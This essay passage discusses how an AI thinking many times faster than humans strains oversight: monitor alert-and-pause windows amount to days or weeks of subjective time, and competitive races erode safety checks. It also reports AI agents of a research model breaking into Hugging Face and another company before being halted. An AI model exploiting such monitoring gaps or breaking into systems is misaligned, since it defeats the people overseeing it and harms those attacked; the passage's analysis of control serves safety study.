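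OpenAI's new rules show how this might work at present speeds. Its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. Those two periods add up to an hour, which is about two subjective days for a mind at s = 50 and six weeks at s = 1,000. OpenAI is also building a system that would end evaluations if nobody answers, which would be the more important safeguard with a much faster mind. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

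Competition is another reason speed limits might not last. With the figures above, a company that checks its AI after every 40 subjective hours gets work done 38 times faster than a person would, while a rival that checks after every 160 hours gets it done 138 times faster. Sandberg expects competitive pressure to be greatest where the fastest competitor takes most of the reward. He cites a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. These teams tend to end up with unsafe AI, especially when they know more about one another's progress.

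Companies do sometimes stop anyway. On 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. But by then its agents had broken into another company, and both stopping and continuing would have hurt OpenAI.

If a speed limit applies to everyone, nobody falls behind by obeying it. Sandberg mentions proposals to delay orders on stock markets so that the fastest traders lose their advantage. An exchange can enforce such a rule because every order passes through its computers. A limit on s would be much harder to enforce, since AI developers run their fastest systems on machines that outsiders can't inspect. Hugging Face had records of thousands of actions by the agents that attacked it, but it learned whose agents they were only when OpenAI got in touch.
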